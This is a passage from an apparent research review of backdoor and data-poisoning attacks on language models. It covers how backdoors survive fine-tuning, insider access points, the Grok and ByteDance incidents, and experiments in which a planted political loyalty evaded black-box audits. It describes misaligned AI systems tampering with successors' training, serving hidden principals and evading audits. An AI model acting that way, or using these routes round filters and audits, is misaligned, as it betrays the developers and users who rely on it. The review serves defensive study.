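| Zhang and colleagues | Four behaviours, in pretraining | 0.6–7 billion | Stronger for prompt repetition, otherwise unclear |
| Zhan and colleagues | Theft of credentials, by fine-tuning | 3–30 billion | None (8%, 20% and 7% left after fine-tuning) |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, in pretraining | 0.6–4 billion | Higher success in the finished agent |
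| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference without a trigger, in pretraining | 0.065–1.3 billion | Smaller share left after fine-tuning |

The last two rows may not conflict, because they measure different things. Graf and colleagues compared the backdoor's effect before and after fine-tuning, which shows how much of it a model keeps. Hu and colleagues mainly measured how strong the backdoor is at the end, which also depends on how well the model learned it. Suppose a small model learns a backdoor that works on 10% of prompts and keeps half of it, while a large model learns one that works on 90% and keeps a third. The large model ends up at 30% and the small one at 5%, even though the large one lost a greater share.

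If the conflict is real, the trigger may be one reason. A brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also changes. A larger model may learn the new style more thoroughly and so lose more of the old preference. A backdoor with a rare trigger is mostly inactive during clean training, so that training is less likely to change it.

The variety of the poison also differed greatly. For each pair of brands, Graf and colleagues used 40 short questions and answers, repeated until they made up the chosen share of the data. At about 50 tokens each, every pair of question and answer would have appeared roughly 1,300 times in the smallest model's training data and 26,000 times in the largest model's. Hu and colleagues had enough topics and styles for 500,000 different documents. A large model might memorize 40 repeated answers word for word, and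 fine-tuning might then make that memorized text irrelevant. This can't be the full explanation, because the preference did carry over to questions outside the poison before fine-tuning, but it fits what Slocum and colleagues found about variety.

Differences in model size and fine-tuning data could also matter. The two sets of models overlap in size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the trend might change direction somewhere in that range. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on writing commands, the skill the payload requires, while Graf and colleagues used general chat and safety data.

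Research on forgetting in general disagrees about whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning can undo up to 80% of what small models gained in pretraining, while larger ones retain more. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting gets worse with size, according to the review of earlier work in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, and concluded that the training method, the data and the ability in question matter more.

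### An experiment that would decide

A good test would plant both the command and the brand preference in models of the same sizes, from about 100 million parameters to at least 4 billion. Both kinds of poison should have the same number of documents and equal variety, and every model should go through the same post-training. The test would measure both effects before and after fine-tuning. To avoid the problem with the chat format, researchers could measure the probability the model assigns to the payload in plain text, much as Graf and colleagues did for brands.

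If larger models kept more of the command but less of the preference, the two experiments' results would differ because of what the attacker planted. If they kept less of both, the attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment would have succeeded more often on larger models because those models learned better during pretraining. If they kept more of both, the most likely causes of the decline in Graf and colleagues' models would be the repeated answers, the fine-tuning data or the inclusion of very small models.

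Each condition would need several runs, since three 1.7-billion-parameter models with identical settings ended up between 24% and 84%. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 processors, so a large developer could easily do these runs. A second series would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grows with the model, to test whether that number is still enough for the backdoor to survive post-training.

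## What can an insider do that an outsider cannot?

An insider can choose the stage at which to intervene, while an outsider has to hope that poison gets past the filters and survives all later training. Poison is already easy to write, and inside access can make it much easier to get the poison into training and keep it there. An insider usually has a harder time avoiding discovery, because most forms of inside access leave a record that could be traced to a person.

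### Points of access

| Access point | Costs it removes or lowers | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Getting in | Changes to the filter's code; known bad samples that now get through |
| Fine-tuning data | Getting in, most of survival | The stored examples and the record of who added them |
| Reward model | Writing, getting in, most of survival | Scores that differ from those of an untampered copy |
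| Training code | Getting in, and survival if the change comes late | Code history; results that the official code doesn't reproduce |
| Stored weights | Getting in, survival | A file whose hash no longer matches the approved one |
| System prompt | Everything to do with training | Readable text and its edit history |

An insider who can add poisoned documents after the filtering step loses none of them to the filter. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An outsider would then need 250,000 documents for 250 to get through, which would still be only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The insider would need only 250. A backdoor planted this early would still have to survive the rest of training.

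An insider may only need to learn how a developer filters its training data. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, foreign agents log in as pretraining engineers, study the filters, and then seed public code repositories with poison that the filters will miss. The logins are the only trace inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the details of their filters secret, even from most of their own staff.

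Fine-tuning data is a more direct route, since tens or hundreds of examples can be enough for a simple payload and less training comes afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less strictly than web text because they associate poisoning with outsiders. The poisoned examples stay on file, but they may not look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model couldn't filter out the poisoned samples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of poisoned examples can also backdoor the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. They suggest restricting access to the classifiers' training data.

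During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the attempts of the model being trained. Someone who tampers with the reward model doesn't need to write examples of the payload, because the model being trained produces the attempts itself. The trigger still has to appear in the tasks, so access to the reward model alone would often not be enough.

An insider who swaps the stored weights for those of a poisoned copy avoids the shared training run, so no later training wears the backdoor away. Comparing the weights' hash with a reference hash exposes the swap immediately, but only if someone checks and the attacker can't also change the reference.

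Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider could put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, the text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. An outsider has to wait for the trigger to turn up or place it somewhere the model will read it. Editing the system prompt takes minutes. It doesn't change the weights, so a malicious prompt isn't itself a backdoor, though it can activate one.

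### Who the insiders might be

Banerjee and Aarne consider an attack by employees moderately likely. A foreign intelligence service might recruit them, or they might act out of ideology or a personal grievance. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with the data and weights, and they attract less attention than executives. The threat of prosecution deters some of them. The US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved, but the law is less clear in other cases. Those would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

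Executives have more power and face weaker controls. They can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for abuse by unaccountable leaders. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only then. These cases show that a company can hide abuse from outsiders for years, but they are weak evidence of how often an AI executive would try it.

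States, the most likely attackers, can become insiders by recruiting staff or stealing credentials. For their proposed security standards, Banerjee and Aarne use a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its third level covers groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The fourth covers operations with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the fifth covers those with 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. Few companies could keep out a fifth-level group. The main restraints on states are the diplomatic consequences of getting caught and the fact that they may not be able to reuse the secret software flaws they exploit to break in.

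The fourth kind of insider is an AI system. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) includes misaligned AI among the possible attackers, acting alone or with people. A model that does research could tamper with its successor's training, on its own or because a person told it to. Forethought thinks poisoning could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a compromised model could then pass its loyalty on to later models.

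Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 probably could not carry out such an attack unaided, but that models might soon be able to. Leading AI companies already use models to help write their code. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Many companies also aim to automate AI research, which would give a misaligned model many opportunities to tamper with its successor's training unless safeguards prevented it. A developer's insider controls therefore have to cover AI agents as well as staff.

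### What has actually happened

The best-known incidents in the US involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it and said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change, and Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working.

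Three months later it happened again, with a more visible effect. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, made early on a Wednesday, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025). Users noticed the same day. xAI admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025), but it didn't disclose who (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*).

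xAI's admissions establish that both changes reached users and that its controls failed to stop them. The explanation that individual employees acted without permission rests on the company's word, and a company has an obvious interest in saying so. Neither change was a hidden trigger. Both were readable instructions that applied to every conversation, which is why people found them so quickly.

Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. ByteDance said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected and that online reports had exaggerated the damage. It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report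 says* (2024).

ByteDance and Tian agree that he interfered with someone's training runs but disagree about almost everything else. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) gives both accounts. ByteDance's internal notice described attacks on training in June and July 2024, motivated by a dispute over how the team shared its resources. Tian denies poisoning anything. He said in a podcast that he had used a program to stop or freeze another intern's runs about five times in ten days because that intern was taking other people's computing resources.

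Five named people from the affected projects give a much more serious account. They say that the sabotage began in March 2024, that Tian added noise to the weights of a text-processing model used in training, and that he altered training code so that a model moved towards larger errors. In some cases, they say, the logs still showed normal values. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of some of these witnesses, which supports their identities but not their technical claims. A court found that Tian had breached his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

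This wasn't a hidden trigger either, since even on the colleagues' account the aim was to make training fail. They also allege that Tian left a "backdoor" on a shared drive, but by this they mean ordinary software for sending commands to the machines, not a behaviour in a model. His access is the main worry. If the colleagues are right, an intern could alter weights and code that other people's training depended on, and the team took more than four months to catch him even though runs kept failing.

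Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes a third case, in which an engineer in Beijing logged in to a server cluster his department had given up and deleted another department's files, apparently to make room for an acquaintance's model. His old password still worked and gave him full administrator rights. The deletion destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models, over the 17 hours before anyone stopped it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentence.

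In each of these cases, the person or the change was caught because the effects were conspicuous. A working backdoor wouldn't make training runs fail or make a model bring up politics in unrelated conversations. The fact that no known incident involved a hidden trigger is therefore weak evidence that no insider has planted one. The incidents are better evidence about motive and access. A workplace dispute or a favour for a friend was enough motive, and the controls that should have stopped the tampering were missing or easy to get around.

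### Do defenders have the advantage?

A secret loyalty that an insider plants in a model is probably easier to defend against than an accidental flaw, partly because someone is responsible for it. If the developer traces the loyalty to an employee, it can remove that person's access and retrain the model with more confidence than if the flaw had arisen from ordinary training, which might produce it again. This advantage is smaller against a state, which can recruit someone else or get back in through the network.

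A secretly loyal model must also serve someone, and the list of plausible candidates is short. They are mainly senior officials in a few countries, leaders of AI companies and technical staff with enough access. Testers can check whether a model favours any of them, but they have no such list when looking for an accidental flaw.

An attacker who compromises one company probably hasn't compromised its rivals, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This would work less well if one company's models were far ahead of the rest, since the weaker models might not be able to evaluate the stronger ones' work. It would fail if the same state had access to several companies.

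An attacker who uses the developer's own AI agents for the technical work has to tell them what to do, so a developer that records and reviews these conversations might catch the attack. Reviewing them is probably easier than inspecting everything the agents produce. A developer can also plant loyalties in test models to learn what signs they leave, though a real attacker may use a method that leaves different signs.

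The main objection is that all of this assumes the defender is honest and in charge. An executive may be able to approve an exception, decide who reads the logs or end an investigation. Removing the culprit's access won't help if the culprit runs the company. I find this objection convincing for the most senior staff, but much less so for an ordinary engineer, who would have to get around controls that other people run. Against executives, someone they can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, would have to run the controls.

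### What raises the cost

The simplest control is to require two people to approve any change to training data, filters or deployed models, so that an attacker has to deceive or recruit a second person. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for all three, together with an independent check that the deployed model is the one the company approved. The rule would have been relevant to Grok, where one employee changed the prompt in February without asking anybody. A second approval adds little if reviewers don't read the changes, and poisoned fine-tuning data may look harmless even to someone who does read it.

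Tamper-evident logs make it easier to detect changes to the record of who did what. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so an attacker who changes an old entry must also rewrite every later entry to hide the change. If another team keeps a copy of the log, comparing the two would reveal even a full rewrite. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that allows data to be written only once. But these measures don't ensure that the program writing the log records events accurately in the first place. According to the ByteDance colleagues, the training logs looked normal while the training itself did not.

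If training were reproducible, so that the same code, data and starting weights always gave exactly the same result, an auditor could check for tampering by rerunning part of a training run and comparing hashes. At present training usually isn't reproducible, partly because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These small differences accumulate, and the auditor can't tell them from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as a problem for further research.

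If training is reproducible, an auditor can check for tampering by rerunning only part of it. If somebody tampered with ten of a run's 1,000 segments, rerunning 50 segments at random would hit at least one of the ten about 40% of the time, using 5% of the original computation. That is a high risk for an employee who could go to prison. The method requires saved weights from the start of each segment. Saving them after every step would take far too much storage. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, 100,000 steps would take up 200 petabytes.

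If rerunning the training produces the same model, that proves only that the model came from the recorded code and data. If the recorded data contains poison, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor too. Reproducible training therefore forces the attacker to leave the poison in the recorded data, but someone still has to check that data to find it.

Dividing control between people limits how much any one of them can do. Someone who edits training data shouldn't also be able to replace the finished weights, and a different team should hold the hashes used to check those weights. Banerjee and Aarne apply the same idea within data filtering. For example, one team might handle spam while another looks for hidden messages, so that no team knows the whole pipeline. They admit that this slows work down, could make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who see everything.

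An attack is still possible with all of these controls in place, but the attacker needs an accomplice or has to break into several systems, and leaves records that an investigator can use years later. Without the controls, one person with the right permissions may be enough.

### What developers have in place

After the May 2025 incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, run a monitoring team around the clock and add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, as they did in February, but not a change to the weights. Users also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

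There is more information about how developers should protect training and weights than about how they actually do. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, which would help expose crude damage to the weights. But Banerjee and Aarne consider infrastructure security in general underdeveloped and say that lost productivity keeps companies from adopting many of the measures they recommend.

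Forethought describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits the finished model. At the next, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt. At the highest, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at the lowest level, where the easiest attack is to swap in a model that nobody has audited. This was an outside researcher's impression, not a survey, and individual companies may have had stronger controls then or added them since.

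Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not reach the highest level before poisoning could become catastrophic, because capable AI would speed up the engineering. But if very capable AI arrives within a few years, Forethought thinks companies are more likely to have reached only the middle level. At that level, an insider could no longer simply swap the model but could still add unrecorded poisoned data, and the company would have to find the backdoor by examining the model alone.

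## How much more does a secret loyalty cost than a fixed trigger?

Most of the backdoors counted so far make a model do one thing the attacker chose in advance, such as switching to German or running a certain command. A secretly loyal model has to serve someone's interests, possibly in situations the attacker never foresaw. That seems harder to teach, so the low numbers for fixed triggers may be a poor guide to how hard it is to plant a loyalty.

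The definition used so far matches the one in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a research agenda published in May 2026 (Kwon et al., 2026). As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises it, the loyalty must be intentional as well as undisclosed, and the actor it serves is called the principal. Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a trigger that the attacker defines to a model that constantly judges for itself whether it can help the principal. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges will help most. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

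| | Attacker fixes the action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker fixes the trigger | After a code word, the model adds one particular security hole | After a code word, the model pursues the principal's interests as it sees fit |
| Model judges the situation | The model praises the principal whenever it thinks praise would help | The model looks for ways to help the principal in all its work |

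The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit someone, while the bottom right corner isn't strictly a backdoor because no particular condition activates it.

Loyalties also differ in what the model does for its principal. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists three forms. The model might promote the principal's interests, it might work harder or drop its restrictions when a request appears to come from the principal, or it might overrate the principal. Overrating the principal is probably the easiest of these to plant, and promoting its interests the hardest.

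Concern about secret loyalties goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which described three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, or AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

### The Grok 4 case

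In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Kwon and colleagues cite the case, but it counts as a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense only if someone caused it on purpose. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The two changes to Grok's system prompt earlier that year were different because someone wrote an instruction each time.

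An accidental loyalty of this sort is quite plausible. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a model that already knows who made it needs to learn little more to favour its maker, and that many people and fictional characters in the training data are loyal to their creators. Training might also happen to reward such loyalty if answers that suited the chief executive tended to score well.

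An accidental loyalty is less dangerous than a planted one, because its beneficiary hasn't planned to exploit it and is more likely to report it. But if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, anyone who plants one deliberately can more plausibly claim it was an accident.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a deliberate secret loyalty. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit a certain politician. Otherwise they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

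This case lies between an ordinary backdoor and a broad loyalty. The model has to recognise an attitude that users can express in countless ways, and identify which politician that attitude favours. But the attacker chooses the kind of help in advance, and the model doesn't generate other ways to serve the politician.

The training file held 60,237 conversations written by other language models. Some showed the loyalty, and the rest showed refusals in near misses, where the user supported the chosen politician without extreme intent or had extreme intent in favour of somebody else. The team then tested the models on new conversations written by a different language model. The table shows how often each model gave the disloyal encouragement.

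| Model | Condition met | Condition not met | Other politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

The first two columns of results come from 200 conversations each and the last from 100. A language model scored the conversations and slightly over-reported the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked 14 of the activations it reported and found that two were wrong, so the true rate could be nearer 60% than 70%.

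Without the refusals (last row), the model also encouraged users with extreme views against the politician, in 39% of those conversations. Its mistakes with other politicians mostly involved those who resembled the principal. It encouraged extremists in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another. It seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on trigger names needed contrasting examples to learn which feature of the prompt mattered. Anyone who wants loyalty to one particular person therefore also needs training examples of similar cases that should not trigger it.

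On ordinary chats the loyal models were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to a possible next token v. The sum runs over all tokens, and the team averaged it over many positions in the text. It came to less than 0.006. This means that when the original model picks a token, the trained model typically gives that token a probability only about 0.6% lower.

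### What 896 against 60,000 means

For comparison, the team trained an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model under the same set-up. The trigger was one fixed sentence and the payload was another, a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 training examples and worked every time by 896.

Dividing 60,237 by 896 gives 67. Training went through the loyalty file about 1.35 times, so the ratio of examples seen is about 90. The experiment doesn't show that a loyalty needs 67 or 90 times as many examples as a fixed trigger.

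The main problem is that 60,237 is the number of conversations in the whole training file. Lamerton and Roger write that the loyalty needed all of them to reach 70%, but they don't report how it developed during training or train on a much smaller file. They might have got the same result with 20,000 conversations, or with 5,000. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many conversations this loyalty needs in this set-up, and they don't establish a lower limit.

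The ratio also depends on what counts as a working backdoor. After about 1,000 examples, the fixed-trigger model produced its payload on 21% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger, and this rate had fallen to 1% by 16,000 examples. The loyal models were wrong on 1.5 to 2.5% of near misses. A fixed trigger of similar precision could therefore have taken up to 16,000 examples, so the ratio might be as low as five.

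Even the 896 is high compared with other experiments. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. The number of examples needed for equally simple backdoors varies about tenfold between set-ups, so dividing the number for a loyalty in one experiment by the number for a trigger in another would be meaningless.

A fixed trigger formed quickly under the same training method, so the method itself can't be what made the loyalty slow to learn. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. That is probably right, but their two cases differ in several ways. The loyalty has a vaguer condition, longer and more varied responses, and a payload that contradicts the model's safety training, while the fixed trigger's payload, a declaration of love, barely conflicts with that training. An experiment that changed one of these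 at a time would show which of them slows learning. If the main obstacle was safety training, a loyalty that never required obviously harmful answers might be much quicker to train.

None of the figures include what it would take to make the loyalty survive further training, because no such training was done. The loyalty may fade under clean fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor did.

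### Diluting the data, and searching it

The team also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on mostly ordinary chats. Each model's training data included about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, while the amount of clean data roughly doubled from one model to the next. The model with the lowest poisoning rate had about 1.5 million examples in total, a realistic size for a post-training dataset.

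They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random samples from each dataset and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data.

| Poisoning rate | Loyalty active when condition met | Samples rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

The differences in activation are within the margin of error. Fourfold dilution therefore made little difference, as with the simpler backdoors in fine-tuning.

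Lamerton and Roger regard monitoring the data as the main defence, because a single flagged sample would be enough to start an investigation. The poison was blatant, and a reviewer would hardly overlook an assistant giving practical advice on political violence. But the last row rests on only three samples, one of them poisoned, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 79%. A reviewer who reads ten flagged samples has a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample if a third of all flagged samples are poisoned, but a 46% chance if only 6% are, though the reviewer can read more.

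The more poisoned data a secret loyalty needs, the easier it is to detect by monitoring, so the minimum amount needed, which is unknown, matters to defenders too. If 50,000 of 1.5 million conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains about three of them. If only 500 are poisoned, a sample of that size would usually contain none.

### Asking the model

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without being able to look inside them. They did this at five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that these can include secret loyalties. The third level adds the activating condition, and the fourth adds the principal instead of the condition. At the fifth, the auditor knows everything.

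They tried five simple techniques: asking directly, starting the model's answer for it, starting a supposedly private scratchpad for it, removing the chat format, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation too. Each combination of model, technique and level got 30 attempts. At the first three levels, no attempt on any model revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the activating condition. Once the auditor knew the principal, between 3% and 6% of attempts worked on the models in the first table. The highest success rate for a single technique on a single model was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. On the models trained with diluted poison, the overall rate was below 1%.

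The team also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model in invented scenarios. Its scores didn't separate loyal models from the originals at the first four levels. At the fifth, it brought out the loyalty in 40 to 50% of the 20 conversations with each of the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, presumably because such a small model agrees to a lot of things.

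The loyalty was weak outside conversations like those it was trained on, which may partly explain why the auditors failed to find it. The diluted models were active in 55 to 65% of the test conversations, but in Petri's conversations, with the condition and principal both known, they were active in only 0, 3 and 0 out of 20. A loyalty that rarely works in new situations is also of limited use to an attacker, so the audits haven't yet tested one that is both reliable and well hidden.

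In the blog version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger suggest that the models may have been too small to generalise, the synthetic conversations may not have been good enough, or the refusals may have made the loyalty too narrow. The model trained without refusals fits the last explanation, since it was active in 70% of Petri's fully informed conversations, but it was also the one that couldn't keep to one politician. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a reliable loyalty and a precise one, at least with data of this quality.

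### Three ways the cost might fall

An attacker might hide the loyalty in data that seems unrelated to it. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) describes the experiments in which Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through number sequences alone. A misaligned model passed on its misalignment through written reasoning, even though the team had filtered out the obvious signs. The effect requires both models to start from the same weights. Training one to imitate the other's output then also tends to shift its weights towards the other's, including in ways that the output doesn't visibly show.

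Draganov and colleagues then got a similar effect between different families of models, as Kwon recounts. They prompted Google's Gemma 3 to love the United Kingdom, removed every overt reference to the country from its answers to general questions, and trained other models on the remaining text. Those models, including GPT-4.1, became pro-British. Neither rewriting every sample with another model nor using a judge given an exact description of the attack prevented this.

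This mainly lowers the risk of discovery. It doesn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed, since Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor still took more than 500 number lists to work reliably. The traits are also simple. Naming the UK as its favourite country is the mildest form of loyalty a model can have, and Kwon sees a large gap between that and working strategically for the UK.

An attacker could also let the model infer what the data leaves out. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler but were individually harmless and not enough to identify him. The model put them together, adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that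 the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, although the training data contained neither that trigger nor that behaviour.

This is the best evidence that a complicated disposition can be trained with little data, since a whole persona took only 90 examples. The examples only had to evoke a character that the model had already learned in pretraining. This also limits the method, because somebody who wants a loyal agent needs a suitable character for the examples to evoke. Neither persona served a living person or had to conceal anything, and it is unknown whether a loyalty that required both would be as easy to evoke.

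The third possibility is to supply the character in pretraining and connect it to the assistant later. Most of the evidence comes from work on making models safer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections in the voice of an assistant with good values, and inserted them into pretraining documents. Ordinary post-training on conversations in the same voice then attached this persona to the assistant. The finished models followed the intended values better and made less harmful choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. In those dilemmas, including the reflections from the start of pretraining worked better than adding them only at the end, by about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained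 on 500 billion.

An attacker could hardly copy this on the same scale. The reflections were added to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total, and post-training then used 300,000 conversations. Much of the benefit disappeared when those conversations didn't match the persona. An outsider who influences only the pretraining data would need the developer's own post-training to match the persona by chance.

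Other results suggest that less might be enough. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on a few hundred questions and answers that described invented chatbots without showing examples of their behaviour, and the models could draw on these descriptions when they later encountered such examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions corresponding to character traits in the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Directions taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen those traits in the finished model, so post-training hadn't replaced them. However, *Alignment Pretraining* found that post-training removed most of the effect of pretraining data on traits such as narcissism.

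Nobody seems to have measured how many post-training examples a given loyalty needs with and without preparation in pretraining. Until someone does, the idea that this preparation reduces the number is only a reasonable guess.

### Can anyone plant a broad loyalty today?

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that training a model to be loyal in the intended way is already possible or nearly so. Today's models can understand what a principal wants. The attacker still risks the loyalty generalising wrongly, for example from one dictator to authoritarian governments in general, which would make it conspicuous. The essay finds little evidence that this will hinder attackers, since both the pro-British models and the models loyal to one politician behaved roughly as intended. It still considers the work too difficult for a single researcher without a lot of help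 from AI.

Kwon is more doubtful. A broadly loyal model has to notice opportunities, weigh the risk of being caught and choose actions that would actually help the principal, without examples to copy. He concedes in a comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a leading model already knows who the principal is and how a loyal agent would act. But he thinks it is hard to use training data to turn this knowledge into a robust disposition to pursue the principal's interests.

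An attacker who wants a model to pursue one specific goal faces the same problem as a developer who wants it to pursue good ones, so if aligning models is very hard, planting a broad loyalty is hard too. In that case, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes, the attacker may end up with a model that has some other hidden goal. The attacker must also teach the model to find out what its principal currently wants and to recognise genuine instructions, which a defender can fake.

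The published experiments fit the doubtful view better. The essay's claim that loyalties haven't spilled over holds only for the models trained on tens of thousands of examples, including refusals, and those models were unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. The one attempt to widen such a loyalty had modest results. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* describes further training of Lamerton and Roger's smallest model, with feedback from another model that applied written principles. The retrained model's responses were spread more evenly over five categories, with the evenness score rising from 0.54 to 0.81, and it got better at distinguishing its principal from other politicians. Audits still found nothing unless the auditor knew the principal. But the same narrow condition still set off the loyalty, the experiment used only one model, and an AI judge did nearly all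 the scoring.

Lamerton and Roger's models, including the one with the widened loyalty, are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. More capable models should understand a principal's interests better and generalise better from few examples. They can also write better training data. All of this would make a secret loyalty easier to plant. No published experiment has produced a loyalty that lets the model choose its own actions, so it is unknown how much easier that kind would be to plant in a more capable model.

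## Can a planted trigger be found by someone who does not know it?

Trying random strings is very unlikely to find even a short trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10^15 possible triggers. A billion prompts that each try one random string would cover about a millionth of them. Longer prompts help, because 1,000 random tokens contain 998 three-token strings. A billion prompts of that length would cover about 0.1% of the possibilities, provided the trigger still works when surrounded by random tokens. For a five-token trigger, they would cover only about one possibility in ten trillion.

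This assumes that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger and gives no hint otherwise. Backdoors from ordinary training usually fall short of that.

### Why real searches can do better

If a string with one correct token produced a slight reaction, a tester could find a three-token trigger one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take at most 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 trials instead of 10^15.

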